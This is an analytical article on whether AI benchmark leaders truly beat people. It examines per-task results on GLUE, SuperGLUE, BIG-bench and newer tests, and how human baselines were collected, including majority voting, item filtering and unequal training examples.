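Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreements outside language. On a suite of 19 image tasks, the winner among 32 models depended on whether the tasks used ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, or scenes that test understanding of spatial structure. If these groups measure different abilities, there may be no single best model. Which model has the highest average then depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite happens to include.

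Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers often treat the highest mean score as evidence of a broader superiority that they have not tested. Oh proposes three simple checks for a comparison between two models, each with a threshold that the leader should exceed. Nothing in the calculations requires both competitors to be models, so they can also be applied to DeBERTa and people:

| Check | How it works | Threshold | DeBERTa against people |
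|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Mean difference between the two, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Win rate | Share of tasks on which the leader scores higher | 60% | 37.5% |
| Breakdown point | Smallest share of tasks whose removal would end the lead | 20% | 12.5% |

DeBERTa's lead fails all three. The effect size is low because the half-point mean difference is small compared with the variation between tasks. The breakdown point is one task in eight because removing MultiRC alone puts people ahead.

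Such weak leads are common. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, in areas including language, speech, video and forecasting. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting benchmark that scored models by squared error. Scoring the same forecasting models on the same data by absolute error lowered the share to 62%. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so a single unusual dataset can affect the mean more.

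Adding tasks may not help. Oh repeated the MMLU analysis with as few as seven subjects and found failure rates similar to those with all 57, possibly because the subjects are so similar in design that extra ones add little independent evidence.

The totals are high partly because a pair counts if it fails any one check. On MMLU, no single check failed more than about 35% of pairs. The thresholds are also a matter of judgment. A model that wins on a minority of tasks may still be the better choice for someone who cares about those tasks or about the average. Oh accepts that mean scores help people find good models, and objects only when researchers use them to claim that one model is better more generally.

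## Does a model that leads on average also lead on each task?

A model that leads on average usually doesn't lead on every task. Systems kept losing to people on some GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks for years after passing the human average, and none of the systems at the top of either leaderboard in 2022 led on every task. DeepMind's Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, is a rare exception. In 2020 it scored above the human reference on all 57 games.

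### GLUE two and a half years later

In July 2019 the best system on GLUE led people by 1.3 points on average but was ahead on only four of the nine tasks. By January 2022 the best system's average lead had grown to more than four points. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores of nine leading systems at that time. The top two were the paper's own Vega v1, from the research arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, and Microsoft's Turing NLR v5. Where a task has two metrics, the table below gives their average.

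| GLUE task | People | Vega v1 | Turing NLR v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 66.4 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.55 | 93.55 | 92.75 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 92.65 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 69.95 | 83.9 | 83.75 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 92.4 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
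| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.2 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| RTE (does a short text imply a statement?) | 93.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 95.9 | 97.9 | 95.9 |
| Average | 87.1 | 91.3 | 91.2 |

Vega v1 beat people on every task except MNLI and RTE. Turing NLR v5 beat them on both of those, but it tied on WNLI and was 0.2 points behind on SST-2. On every task, at least one of the nine systems beat people, but no single system beat them on all the tasks. Looking only at the best score for each task would hide this.

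MRPC and QQP, two tasks that involve judging whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, account for about 63% of Vega v1's net lead. But that lead depends on them less than DeBERTa's depended on MultiRC, because Vega v1 would still beat people by two points on average if both tasks were removed.

Zhong and colleagues describe Vega v1 as the first system to exceed human performance on SST-2 and WNLI. It is the only one of the nine systems to exceed the human scores on both tasks, but their table also lists a DeBERTa-based system that scored 96.6 on WNLI, above the human score of 95.9.

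Vega v1's own WNLI score came from an unusual method, transductive fine-tuning. The model predicted answers to the test questions, trained on those predictions along with the ordinary training data, and repeated the process. It therefore trained on the test questions, though without access to the answer key. SuperGLUE's rules, set out by Wang and colleagues, forbid any use of the unlabelled test data in developing a system.

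### Later leaders on SuperGLUE

Declerck and colleagues compare people with the five systems that led SuperGLUE at the time: Vega v2, ST-MoE-32B, Turing NLR v5, ERNIE 3.0 and PaLM. For CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, they report only the F1 score.

| Task | People | Best of the five | System with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | ST-MoE-32B |
| CB (F1) | 95.8 | 98.6 | Vega v2 and ERNIE 3.0 |
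| COPA | 100 | 99.4 | Vega v2 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 81.8 | 89.6 | ST-MoE-32B |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 91.7 | 96.4 | Turing NLR v5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | Vega v2 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.7 | ST-MoE-32B |
| WSC | 100 | 98.6 | Vega v2 |
| Winogender (gender parity) | 99.3 | 100 | Vega v2 |
| Expert-written diagnostic set | 76.6 | 72.9 | PaLM |

People stayed ahead on COPA, WSC and WiC, three of the eight official tasks. On COPA and WSC, the systems had almost no room to improve. Vega v2's scores correspond to three mistakes in 500 COPA items and two in 146 WSC items.

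On WiC, the task about word senses, DeBERTa scored 77.5 in January 2021, and the best of the five later leaders scored only 77.7. The system ranked sixth in October 2022 scored slightly higher than any of them, with 77.9, according to *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), the technical report on Vega v2.

Vega v2 beat DeBERTa by 2.8 points on RTE, 2.7 on WSC and 1.0 on COPA, all tasks on which DeBERTa had trailed people. These gains account for most of the one-point increase in the overall average. But on WiC, Vega v2 scored 0.1 points lower than DeBERTa. The models may have lacked some knowledge of word meanings, or the answer key may contain enough doubtful labels to stop anyone from scoring much higher.

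### Did systems beat people on six tasks out of ten?

Declerck and colleagues count ten SuperGLUE tasks, including the two diagnostic sets, and report that machines outperform people on six. The count matches their table, but one of the six is Vega v2's perfect gender parity score on Winogender, which a system can achieve by giving the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues call a high parity score "meaningless unless accompanied by high accuracy", and the table does not include accuracy.

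Vega v2's score on the other diagnostic set suggests that its parity score is indeed meaningless. It scored −0.4 on the expert-written set, where guessing scores about 0. Wang and colleagues tested two very simple programs on the same sets:

| System | Expert-written set | Gender parity | Winogender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | 0.0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Averages the meanings of the words, ignoring their order | −0.4 | 100 | 50.0 |
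| Vega v2 | −0.4 | 100 | not listed |

Vega v2 has exactly the same two scores as the program that ignores word order. SuperGLUE requires teams to use their RTE model for the expert-written set, and Vega v2 had the best RTE score of the five leaders. The other four scored between 92.6 and 94.1 on RTE and between 67.8 and 72.9 on the expert-written set. A model that beat them all on RTE is unlikely to do no better than guessing on such a similar task. The Vega team most likely submitted placeholder answers for these unofficial sets. A Winogender accuracy of about 50% would support this.

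Without Vega v2, the best parity score is 96.1, below the human score of 99.3. In the corrected count, machines and people each lead on five measures. On the official tasks alone, machines lead on five and people on three.

### PaLM on BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a suite of more than 200 tasks on subjects from childhood development to software. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced that Google's PaLM had done better than the average person on a set of 58 of them. The model was not fine-tuned on the tasks and was given only five examples of each in its prompt.

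The same announcement reports that PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, which is below the 60% that children aged 9 to 12 solve on average.

People also did better on many BIG-bench tasks. Researchers collected 23 tasks on which no model had a reported score above the average human rater's, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that PaLM and other leading models remained below the average rater on these tasks when asked to answer directly.

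Some of the 23 tasks on which people led may not be among the 58 in PaLM's average, so PaLM did not necessarily lose on 23 of those 58. People may also have led on more than 23 BIG-bench tasks, because the count leaves out tasks with fewer than 103 examples, tasks with more than three parts and tasks scored by certain metrics.

Comparing models with the best person instead of the average one gives a very different result. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a summary of the original BIG-bench experiments, reports that no model beat the best-performing person on any task. The people in those experiments could search the internet.

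### Uneven results in newer tests

People can also lose on average while leading on particular tasks. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. People came fourth overall. But when the results were grouped by type of task and language, people had the highest score in 5 of the 14 groups, beating even the three models that ranked above them overall. People did particularly well at judging sentiment in languages other than English and similarity of meaning in Arabic.

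Stanford HAI gives a more striking contrast in the *AI Index Report 2026*. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the time limit for human contestants. Yet on ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 designs of analog clock, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. (A chart in the same chapter has slightly different figures, 50.6% and 90.7%.)

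These results come from different systems, since the best clock reader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, not Gemini Deep Think. Results within Google's Gemini family in 2025 were even more uneven. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that year that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the first ClockBench results, at just 13.3%.

On ClockBench, the best model trailed people by about 76 points in the 2025 results and by about 40 in March 2026. Models have improved since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

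The gaps differ on other tests in the Stanford HAI survey. The best model scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while human experts scored 81.2%. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and other images, the best model scored 0.4 points below the best human expert. How models compare with people on a suite of such tests would depend heavily on whether the suite included a clock-reading test.

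### Differences within one task

A task score is itself an average over items, so it can hide weaknesses in the same way. Suppose a test has 80 ordinary sentences and 20 sentences with double negatives, and that people and a model get these results:

| Kind of item | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Double negatives | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Total | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

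The model and the people are both 90% accurate overall, but the model gets 40% of the double negatives wrong and the people only 10%. The people would be the better choice for processing contracts full of double negatives.

Turing NLR v5 beat people on MNLI's average score but not on both of its parts. Half of the score comes from kinds of text that also appear in the training data, such as fiction or government reports, and half from kinds that don't. The model led on the familiar kinds, 92.6 to 92.0, but trailed on the unfamiliar ones, 92.4 to 92.8.

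The other systems in Zhong and colleagues' table show the same pattern. All nine did slightly worse on unfamiliar kinds of text than on familiar ones, and none matched people on the unfamiliar kinds. The differences are small, and the human scores come from a sample of items, so chance may explain part of the gap. But training on similar texts would naturally help models more on the familiar kinds.

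Larger differences appear in GLUE's diagnostic set, which groups items by the kind of reasoning they require. Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that models had improved on double negation but still scored near or below chance on some other kinds. One difficult kind is inference from the general to the specific, such as concluding that nobody bought a red car because nobody bought a car. The inference fails without the negation, since someone who bought a car may have bought a blue one.

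Accuracy also doesn't measure how wrong an answer is. In the first ClockBench results, people who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while the best model's median error was an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is about as bad as random guessing, according to The Decoder. Even if a model read as many clocks correctly as people did, its mistakes could be much more likely to make someone miss a train.

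### Do the remaining gaps close?

A developer could reply that the tasks where people still lead are the ones where models will overtake them next. This has often been true. In 2019, Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps on RTE and WNLI to be difficult to close. The best models then scored 86.3 on RTE, compared with 93.6 for people, and 90.4 on WNLI, compared with about 96. By January 2022, some systems scored higher than people on both.

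Models also caught up with people on most of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that researchers chose because earlier models did worse than people on them. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on 17 of the tasks. By February 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many of them, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement.

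AI can improve so quickly that a list of human advantages is out of date before it is published. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern, among the tests on which people keep a clear lead. It reports that leading systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025, while 62% of human attempts succeeded. But Stanford HAI lists a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. That is well above the 62% success rate for human attempts, although nearly every puzzle has been solved by at least one person.

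The Atari agent that Mnih and colleagues described in 2015 scored more than 75% of the human reference on 29 of 49 games, but not on the other 20. About five years later, Agent57 passed the reference on all 57 games in the standard suite. This was a much stronger result than a high average, though it didn't make Agent57 better than the best human players.

On WiC, the gap with the human baseline did not close, at least while teams were still competing on SuperGLUE. Nearly two years of work on larger models and better training methods raised the best scores by less than half a point.

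A gap can also reopen when a more general model replaces a specialized one. Specialized systems had already come within a point of people on COPA. In early tests that Declerck and colleagues cite, ChatGPT scored only 58.0 on COPA, where guessing would score about 50, and 64.6 on WiC. It was not fine-tuned for the tasks or given examples of them.

Today's models are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 and may well have passed people on WiC. The official leaderboard doesn't show whether they have, because developers of leading models no longer submit results to it, according to *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA. Once the best averages had passed the human baseline and stopped rising, developers had little reason to keep testing new models on the tasks where people were still ahead.

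## How were the human scores collected?

GLUE's human scores all come from one study, which used much the same procedure for every task. SuperGLUE's human scores come from five studies, which differ in how many people answered each item and in how the researchers turned those answers into a score.

### The GLUE procedure

Researchers had already published human scores for some GLUE tasks, but their methods varied widely. Nangia and Bowman therefore collected new answers for all nine tasks in four steps:

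1. Crowdworkers on a platform called Hybrid read short instructions and practised on 20 random items, five to a page, with a button that revealed the right answers.
2. Workers who got less than 65% of the practice items right could not continue.
3. The rest answered 500 random test items per task, with five different workers for each item. For WNLI, which has only 147 test items, they answered 145.
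4. The researchers took the majority vote on each item and had GLUE's organisers score the results against the private answer key.

The pass mark was a weak filter. On a task with two possible answers, a worker who guessed at random would have about a 13% chance of getting at least 13 of 20 right. Workers could also change their answers after pressing the button. Nangia and Bowman set the mark low on purpose, intending only to encourage a reasonable effort. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the test.

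Two tasks needed their own rules for combining answers. MNLI has three labels, so five votes can split two, two and one, which happened on about 2% of items. The researchers broke these ties by choosing the tied label that was more common in the development set, a separate batch of labelled items. For STS-B, annotators rated how similar two sentences were, so the researchers averaged the five ratings.

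People and models didn't always get the same question. In CoLA, models predict whether a sentence is grammatical. The instructions for people asked whether the speaker was a native speaker of English, and gave "The problem perceives easily" as an example of a sentence that probably came from a non-native speaker. Workers could answer this without understanding the technical notion of grammaticality, but the two questions can have different answers, since native speakers make mistakes and learners produce many correct sentences.

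### SuperGLUE's five sources

Wang and colleagues took four of SuperGLUE's eight human scores from earlier papers. The RTE score came from the GLUE study and the MultiRC score from Khashabi and colleagues. The ReCoRD and WiC scores came from the papers that introduced those tasks (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018; Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018).

For the remaining four tasks and the two diagnostic sets, Wang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their procedure resembled GLUE's but had a stricter entry test. Workers practised on up to 30 items and could continue only if they completed at least five and scored at or above the median for all workers.

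| Task | Who answered | Test items | How the answers became a score | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, CB, COPA | Crowdworkers, five per item | 100 per task | Majority vote | $23.75 |
| WSC | Crowdworkers, five per item | 146 (all) | Majority vote | $23.75 |
| Both diagnostic sets | Crowdworkers, five per item | 100 per set | Majority vote | $23.75 |
| RTE | Crowdworkers, five per item | 500 | Majority vote | $17 |
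| WiC | Four annotators, working separately | 100 each | Mean of the four scores | Not stated |
| MultiRC | Four native English speakers | Part of the test set | Average of four decisions, with a cut-off | Not stated |
| ReCoRD | Crowdworkers, one per item | 10,000 (all) | Each answer scored by itself | $3.60 when checking items |

In describing how crowdworkers checked ReCoRD's items, Zhang and colleagues report that 2,257 workers took part and were paid an average of $3.60 an hour. They then collected one more answer to each item to measure human performance, but they don't say how many people supplied these answers or what they were paid.

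The four WiC annotators scored 79, 79, 80 and 82. Two of them shared 50 items, so there were 350 different items in all, although Declerck and colleagues count 300.

The human score for MultiRC is harder to reconstruct. Declerck and colleagues describe a majority vote on a test set of 166 items, but with four people the vote could split evenly. Khashabi and colleagues say they averaged the four decisions on each suggested answer. They turned such averages into a yes or no with a cut-off tuned on the development set, so the human score depends on that cut-off as well as on the four people's decisions.

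The 166 items are probably paragraphs. SuperGLUE's test set has about 1,800 questions, which would be about 11 per paragraph, as in the full MultiRC dataset. Neither paper gives the size of the subset that the four people answered. Khashabi and colleagues report the human F1 of 81.8, but not the exact match score of 51.9 that appears in the SuperGLUE paper. DeBERTa's overall lead depends on the exact match score, which is one of the least documented numbers in the human row.

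The average of 89.8 therefore combines majority-vote scores on five tasks, a score from the pooled judgment of four people on one task, and scores for people working alone on two. No person or team ever scored 89.8 on the whole suite. Someone who took all eight tests alone would probably score lower than the published baseline on the five majority-vote tasks. A team that voted on every task might beat the published scores on WiC and ReCoRD.

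### What a majority vote does to a score

Suppose that a task has two possible answers, that each of five voters is right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when five, four or three of them are right, which has the probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

For voters who are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, or 94.2% after rounding.

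| Each voter is right | The majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

Voting removes mistakes that only one or two people make, but it increases the rate of mistakes that most people make, as the first row shows.

The human score of 100 on COPA means at least three of the five workers were right on each of the 100 items, so in principle up to two-fifths of the individual answers could have been wrong. On BoolQ, the majority vote scored 89.0, which five independent voters could achieve if each were right only 74% of the time. Real voters make some of the same mistakes, so the workers were probably more accurate than that. But DeBERTa's score of 90.4, just above the majority vote, may have been well above a typical worker's.

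WiC has the opposite problem, because its human score of 80.0 is an average for individuals. If five people had voted on each question, each independently right 80% of the time, the majority answer would have scored 94.2. That would have raised the human average across the eight tasks by 1.8 points to 91.6, above DeBERTa's 90.3. A WiC score slightly above 84 would have been enough to keep people ahead.

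However, the WiC annotators' mistakes don't look independent. Two of them had 50 items in common and gave the same answer on 80% of those. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 68% of items (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). Agreement on 80% implies that both were wrong on about 10%.

These figures don't settle how much a vote would have helped. Two very different patterns would produce both 80% accuracy and 80% agreement:

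- Everyone gets about 9% of the items wrong, perhaps because the key is wrong, and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, with independent mistakes. A vote of five would then score about 90.
- Everyone gets 60% of the items right and guesses on the other 40%. A vote would still score only 80, because a majority of five guesses is no better than one guess.

The first pattern would have put people ahead of DeBERTa on SuperGLUE, and the second would have changed nothing. The agreement rate is uncertain with only 50 shared items, so the benefit of voting on WiC could be anywhere from nothing to most of the 1.8 points.

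A vote might not have helped much on ReCoRD, the other task that scored people individually. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the items people got wrong and found that, for most of them, people had narrowed the choice to a few names without finding a unique answer. In many cases, two names fitted equally well unless the reader had specific background knowledge. If most voters have to guess between two names, their vote won't reliably pick the right one.

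### One annotator against the others

SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, shows how much the scoring rule can matter even when everyone answers the same questions. A reader answers each question by highlighting words in a Wikipedia passage. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write the questions and highlight the answers, then collected at least two more answers to each development and test question from other workers. They put human performance at an F1 of 86.8, based on how well the annotators agreed.

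In SQuAD 1.1, the version that most teams used, the researchers treated one annotator's answer as the human attempt and the remaining answers as the key. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimates people, and an example from the SQuAD paper shows why. The question is where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the answer is "within a cloud". Suppose two annotators highlight those words and a third highlights only "a cloud". If the third answer is the human attempt, its exact match is 0. Its F1 is 66.7, because the scorer ignores "a" and the answer contains only one of the key's two remaining words.

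A model that gives the same answer, "a cloud", would score 100 on both metrics. The scorer compares the model's answer with all three human answers and keeps the best match, so the third annotator's answer now counts as correct.

*FQuAD* (2020), a French test modelled on SQuAD, uses a variant of this rule. It scores each of three human answers against the other two and averages the results. The score then doesn't depend on which annotator is picked, but each person still has only two answers to match. On the first version's test set, people had an F1 of 92.1 but an exact match of only 78.4. The annotators usually highlighted much the same words but often disagreed about where the answer began or ended.

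A change of method can also make a model look much closer to human performance. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, gives the SQuAD team's human F1 as 90.5 but reports 80.7 from "a different methodology". The best published model at the time scored 77.8, nearly 13 points below the first estimate and about 3 below the second. Models did not pass 91.2, the human F1 that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists for SQuAD 1.1, until September 2018.

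The next version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the passage doesn't answer. Its creators also switched to a majority vote, with an average of 4.8 answers per question. They broke ties by preferring an answer to no answer and a shorter answer to a longer one. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the SQuAD 2.0 paper, acknowledges that scoring a single person had probably made the earlier human figure too low. The human scores on the two versions therefore differ in both method and question difficulty.

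XTREME, a suite of nine tasks in dozens of languages, uses human scores carried over from one language to others rather than scores from speakers of each language. Declerck and colleagues report that people led the best system by 8 points overall. This lead may be real, but a carried-over score cannot show whether translation made some questions confusing, or whether speakers of another language would find the questions equally easy.

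### Choices that raised the human scores

Several decisions about what to include in SuperGLUE helped people. The makers of ReCoRD generated about 770,000 items automatically from news articles and then filtered them twice:

1. They removed the 68% that an existing reading model answered correctly, which left 244,000.
2. They had crowdworkers answer the rest. One worker tried each item, and only about half of the answers agreed with the key. For the development and test sets, Zhang and colleagues kept only items that two workers had both answered correctly.

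Another worker then answered each remaining item, and the human exact match of 91.3 comes from these answers. Before the second filter, the same kind of worker had scored only about 50%. Many of the rejected items were probably faulty, since nobody had read them before, and removing those improves the test. But the filter would also have removed some sound items that one of the two workers happened to get wrong. Together, the two filters widened the initial gap between people and models by removing items that were easy for a model and items that were hard for people.

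Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados similarly pruned WiC. Dictionaries often split a word into senses that readers can barely tell apart, so WiC leaves out sentence pairs that use a word in two senses that are too close. On a sample of 100 removed pairs, two annotators scored 56 and 58, not much better than guessing. The human score of 80 therefore applies only to the clearer distinctions that remained.

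For CB, Wang and colleagues kept only items on which earlier annotators had agreed more than 80% of the time, and used some of the more ambiguous excluded items for practice. In the test itself, workers rated on a seven-point scale how certain a speaker was that a statement was true. The researchers grouped these ratings into CB's three labels before taking the vote. Human accuracy was 98.9%.

An experiment on GLUE suggests that selecting for agreement helps people more than models. When Nangia and Bowman counted only the items on which all five workers had agreed, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. The comparison exaggerates the effect because the same votes selected the items and produced the human score, whereas in CB the items were selected by agreement among other people. Even so, part of the human gain probably came from removing items with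 unclear instructions or doubtful labels, which a model can partly learn to handle from its training data.

The choice of tasks had an effect too. Wang and colleagues rejected several candidate tasks because people had little or no lead over BERT:

| Rejected task | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki (do two similar sentences mean the same?) | 84.0 | 91.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions (is a question sincere?) | 66.7 | 67.2 |
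| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing (does a label fit a phrase?) | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| GAP (which person does a pronoun refer to?) | 94.9 | 91.0 |

The PAWS-Wiki scores are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores. BERT also matched people at predicting how much empathy the writer of a message felt, and beat them at predicting distress.

Adding PAWS-Wiki as a ninth task would have lowered the human average from 89.8 to 89.1. If DeBERTa had only matched BERT on that task, its average would have been 90.5, and its lead over humans would have grown from half a point to 1.3 points.

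That calculation assumes 84% is a fair measure of how well people can do the task, but Wang and colleagues called their baselines for the rejected tasks conservative. They warned that the scores depended on how clear the instructions were and on how able and engaged the workers were.

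## How much does the human score depend on who is asked and under what conditions?

On a single task, the human score can vary by more than 25 points. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model configurations what "they" meant in comments from the discussion site Reddit. It could refer to a group, to one specific person or to nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". The answers provide several possible human baselines:

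| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who listed English-language expertise | 68.5 |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 69.0 |
| Twenty annotators selected for their accuracy | 78.5 |
| Local linguistics students | 80.8 |
| Majority vote of 48 students and self-described experts | 86.2 |
| Best individual | 95.7 |

The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5, so it beat every human baseline except the best individual. A model with a score of 80 would have easily beaten the crowdworkers, roughly tied with the students, and clearly lost to the majority vote.

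Crowdworkers who claimed to be experts were no more accurate than the others. The students scored about 12 points higher than either group, even though the crowdworkers were native English speakers and the students were not. But there were only seven students, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best individual's score probably owes something to luck, since it was the highest among 73 people who each judged 48 comments.

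### Crowdworkers and linguists

On CoLA, GLUE's grammar task, linguistics doctoral students scored 71.3 and the crowdworkers 66.4. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, calculated the students' score from the majority vote of five people on 200 sentences, so one more sentence judged correctly or incorrectly would have changed it by about a point. DeBERTa later scored 71.5, which is clearly above the crowdworkers but effectively tied with the students.

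Expertise may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because they judged different sentences and the crowdworkers' instructions referred to native speakers rather than grammar.

Replacing the crowdworkers' score with the students' would have raised the human average on GLUE from 87.1 to 87.6. Microsoft's MT-DNN would then have only tied the human average in June 2019 instead of beating it.

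Even the students' score may reflect the answer key more than how well people know grammar. The key records the judgments of the linguists who originally published the sentences, and the students' majority disagreed with it on 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two of those 13 percentage points to errors in scanning the original publications, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect.

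The students agreed with one another much more than with the key. The average student's judgments had a correlation of 85.2 with the group's majority vote but only 69.7 with the key. Voting therefore raised their score by less than two points, to 71.3. A model that scores higher than that agrees with the published judgments more closely than these linguists did. It may be better at judging grammar, or it may have learned the habits of particular authors from the 8,551 training sentences, since much of the test comes from the same publications.

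### Twenty examples against 364,000

On some GLUE tasks, models saw far more examples than people did. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT trained on 364,000 examples, while the crowdworkers saw only 20. Nangia and Bowman also had trouble writing short instructions that matched the answer key, because they didn't have the material its creators had used. BERT could learn the unwritten rules from its training data, which the crowdworkers had little chance to do.

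Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on fewer examples to test how much this mattered. The table shows the results on QQP and on MRPC, a similar task with ordinary sentences. Each score is the average of accuracy and F1.

| Who answered | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| People, after 20 examples | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT, all training examples (3,700 for MRPC, 364,000 for QQP) | 87.4 | 80.7 |
| BERT, 5,000 examples | not applicable | 71.6 |
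| BERT, 1,000 examples | 81.4 | 66.8 |
| BERT, 500 examples | 77.4 | 63.3 |

When trained on only 1,000 examples, BERT scored below people on both MRPC and QQP. It had also beaten people on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, but lost that lead when trained on only 5,000 examples. BERT's lead on these tasks therefore depended on training that the crowdworkers never had. The same problem affects later results, since MRPC and QQP supplied most of Vega v1's lead over people on GLUE in 2022.

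A developer could reply that none of this matters to users of the finished system. A company that needs to find duplicate questions can train a model on 364,000 examples, but is unlikely to train its staff on that many. If the model does the job better, the company has good reason to use it. This is a fair defence of the result as a comparison of finished products, but a much weaker defence of a claim about general language understanding, which should include the ability to learn a new task from a short explanation.

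People and models would differ in prior experience even if they were given the same number of examples. An adult has used language for decades, and BERT had trained on a large amount of text before it saw any GLUE examples.

Newer comparisons can give people more practice than models. Hartmann gave both the same 250-word explanation, but only the people worked through ten examples first. The explanation caused some of their mistakes. It classed words such as "everyone" as plural, but many people labelled these words generic because another part of the instructions seemed to support that. Accepting that answer would have raised the selected annotators' average from 78.5 to 79.7. The models tended to follow the instructions as written, which helped their scores here but would not help a researcher notice that the instructions were inconsistent.

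### Fifteen minutes to search a book

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, such as novels, legal files and collections of computer code. Human experts scored 53.7% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%. The median text has 54,000 words, which would take about three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. The experts could search the files, and after 15 minutes they could give up by answering "I don't know".

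The experts gave up on 8% of the questions, and each of these counted as wrong. With four choices per question, guessing would have added about two points to their score. That would have halved o1-preview's lead, unless the model also left questions unanswered and received the same credit for them. We don't know how much further an extra hour would have raised the experts' score.

The way Bai and colleagues selected questions also lowered the human score. The experts answered the questions while reviewing them. When a reviewer found the right answer within three minutes, the question went back to its writer for revision. Writers also earned a 50-yuan bonus for questions that the reviewer couldn't solve in ten minutes and that at least two of three AI models got wrong. On questions that combined several academic papers, reviewers scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

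The selection of questions also worked against models, but less directly against o1-preview, the model that beat the human score. A question went back for revision if three smaller models all answered it correctly, and o1-preview was not one of them. The human score, by contrast, came from the same reviewers whose quick correct answers had led to revisions.

"Expert" also meant something different here than on tests taken by people with doctorates. Bai and colleagues chose the 24 reviewers by field and year of study from 97 question writers, almost all recruited from universities. For nearly half of the 97, the highest degree held or in progress was a bachelor's.

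The result is still useful to someone who needs a quick answer about a long document and can't pay a specialist to read it all, but it doesn't show that o1-preview understood the documents better than someone who had read them.

### When the people have AI assistants

Other comparisons give people much more help. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices or changing airline bookings. For its human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the AI system in the comparison ran on.

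Averaged over the seven tasks, the human attempts scored 58% and the AI system 54%. Counting only the stronger human attempt on each task raises the human average to 66%, while counting only the weaker one lowers it to just under 50%, below the AI system. Only two people attempted each task, so a different pair could easily have put the AI system ahead.

This baseline measures what people can do with an AI assistant, so it gives little evidence of how well they would do alone. The participants contributed partly by asking better questions. Each task began with a vague request from a simulated customer, who gave details only when asked. Participants drew out 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 working alone.

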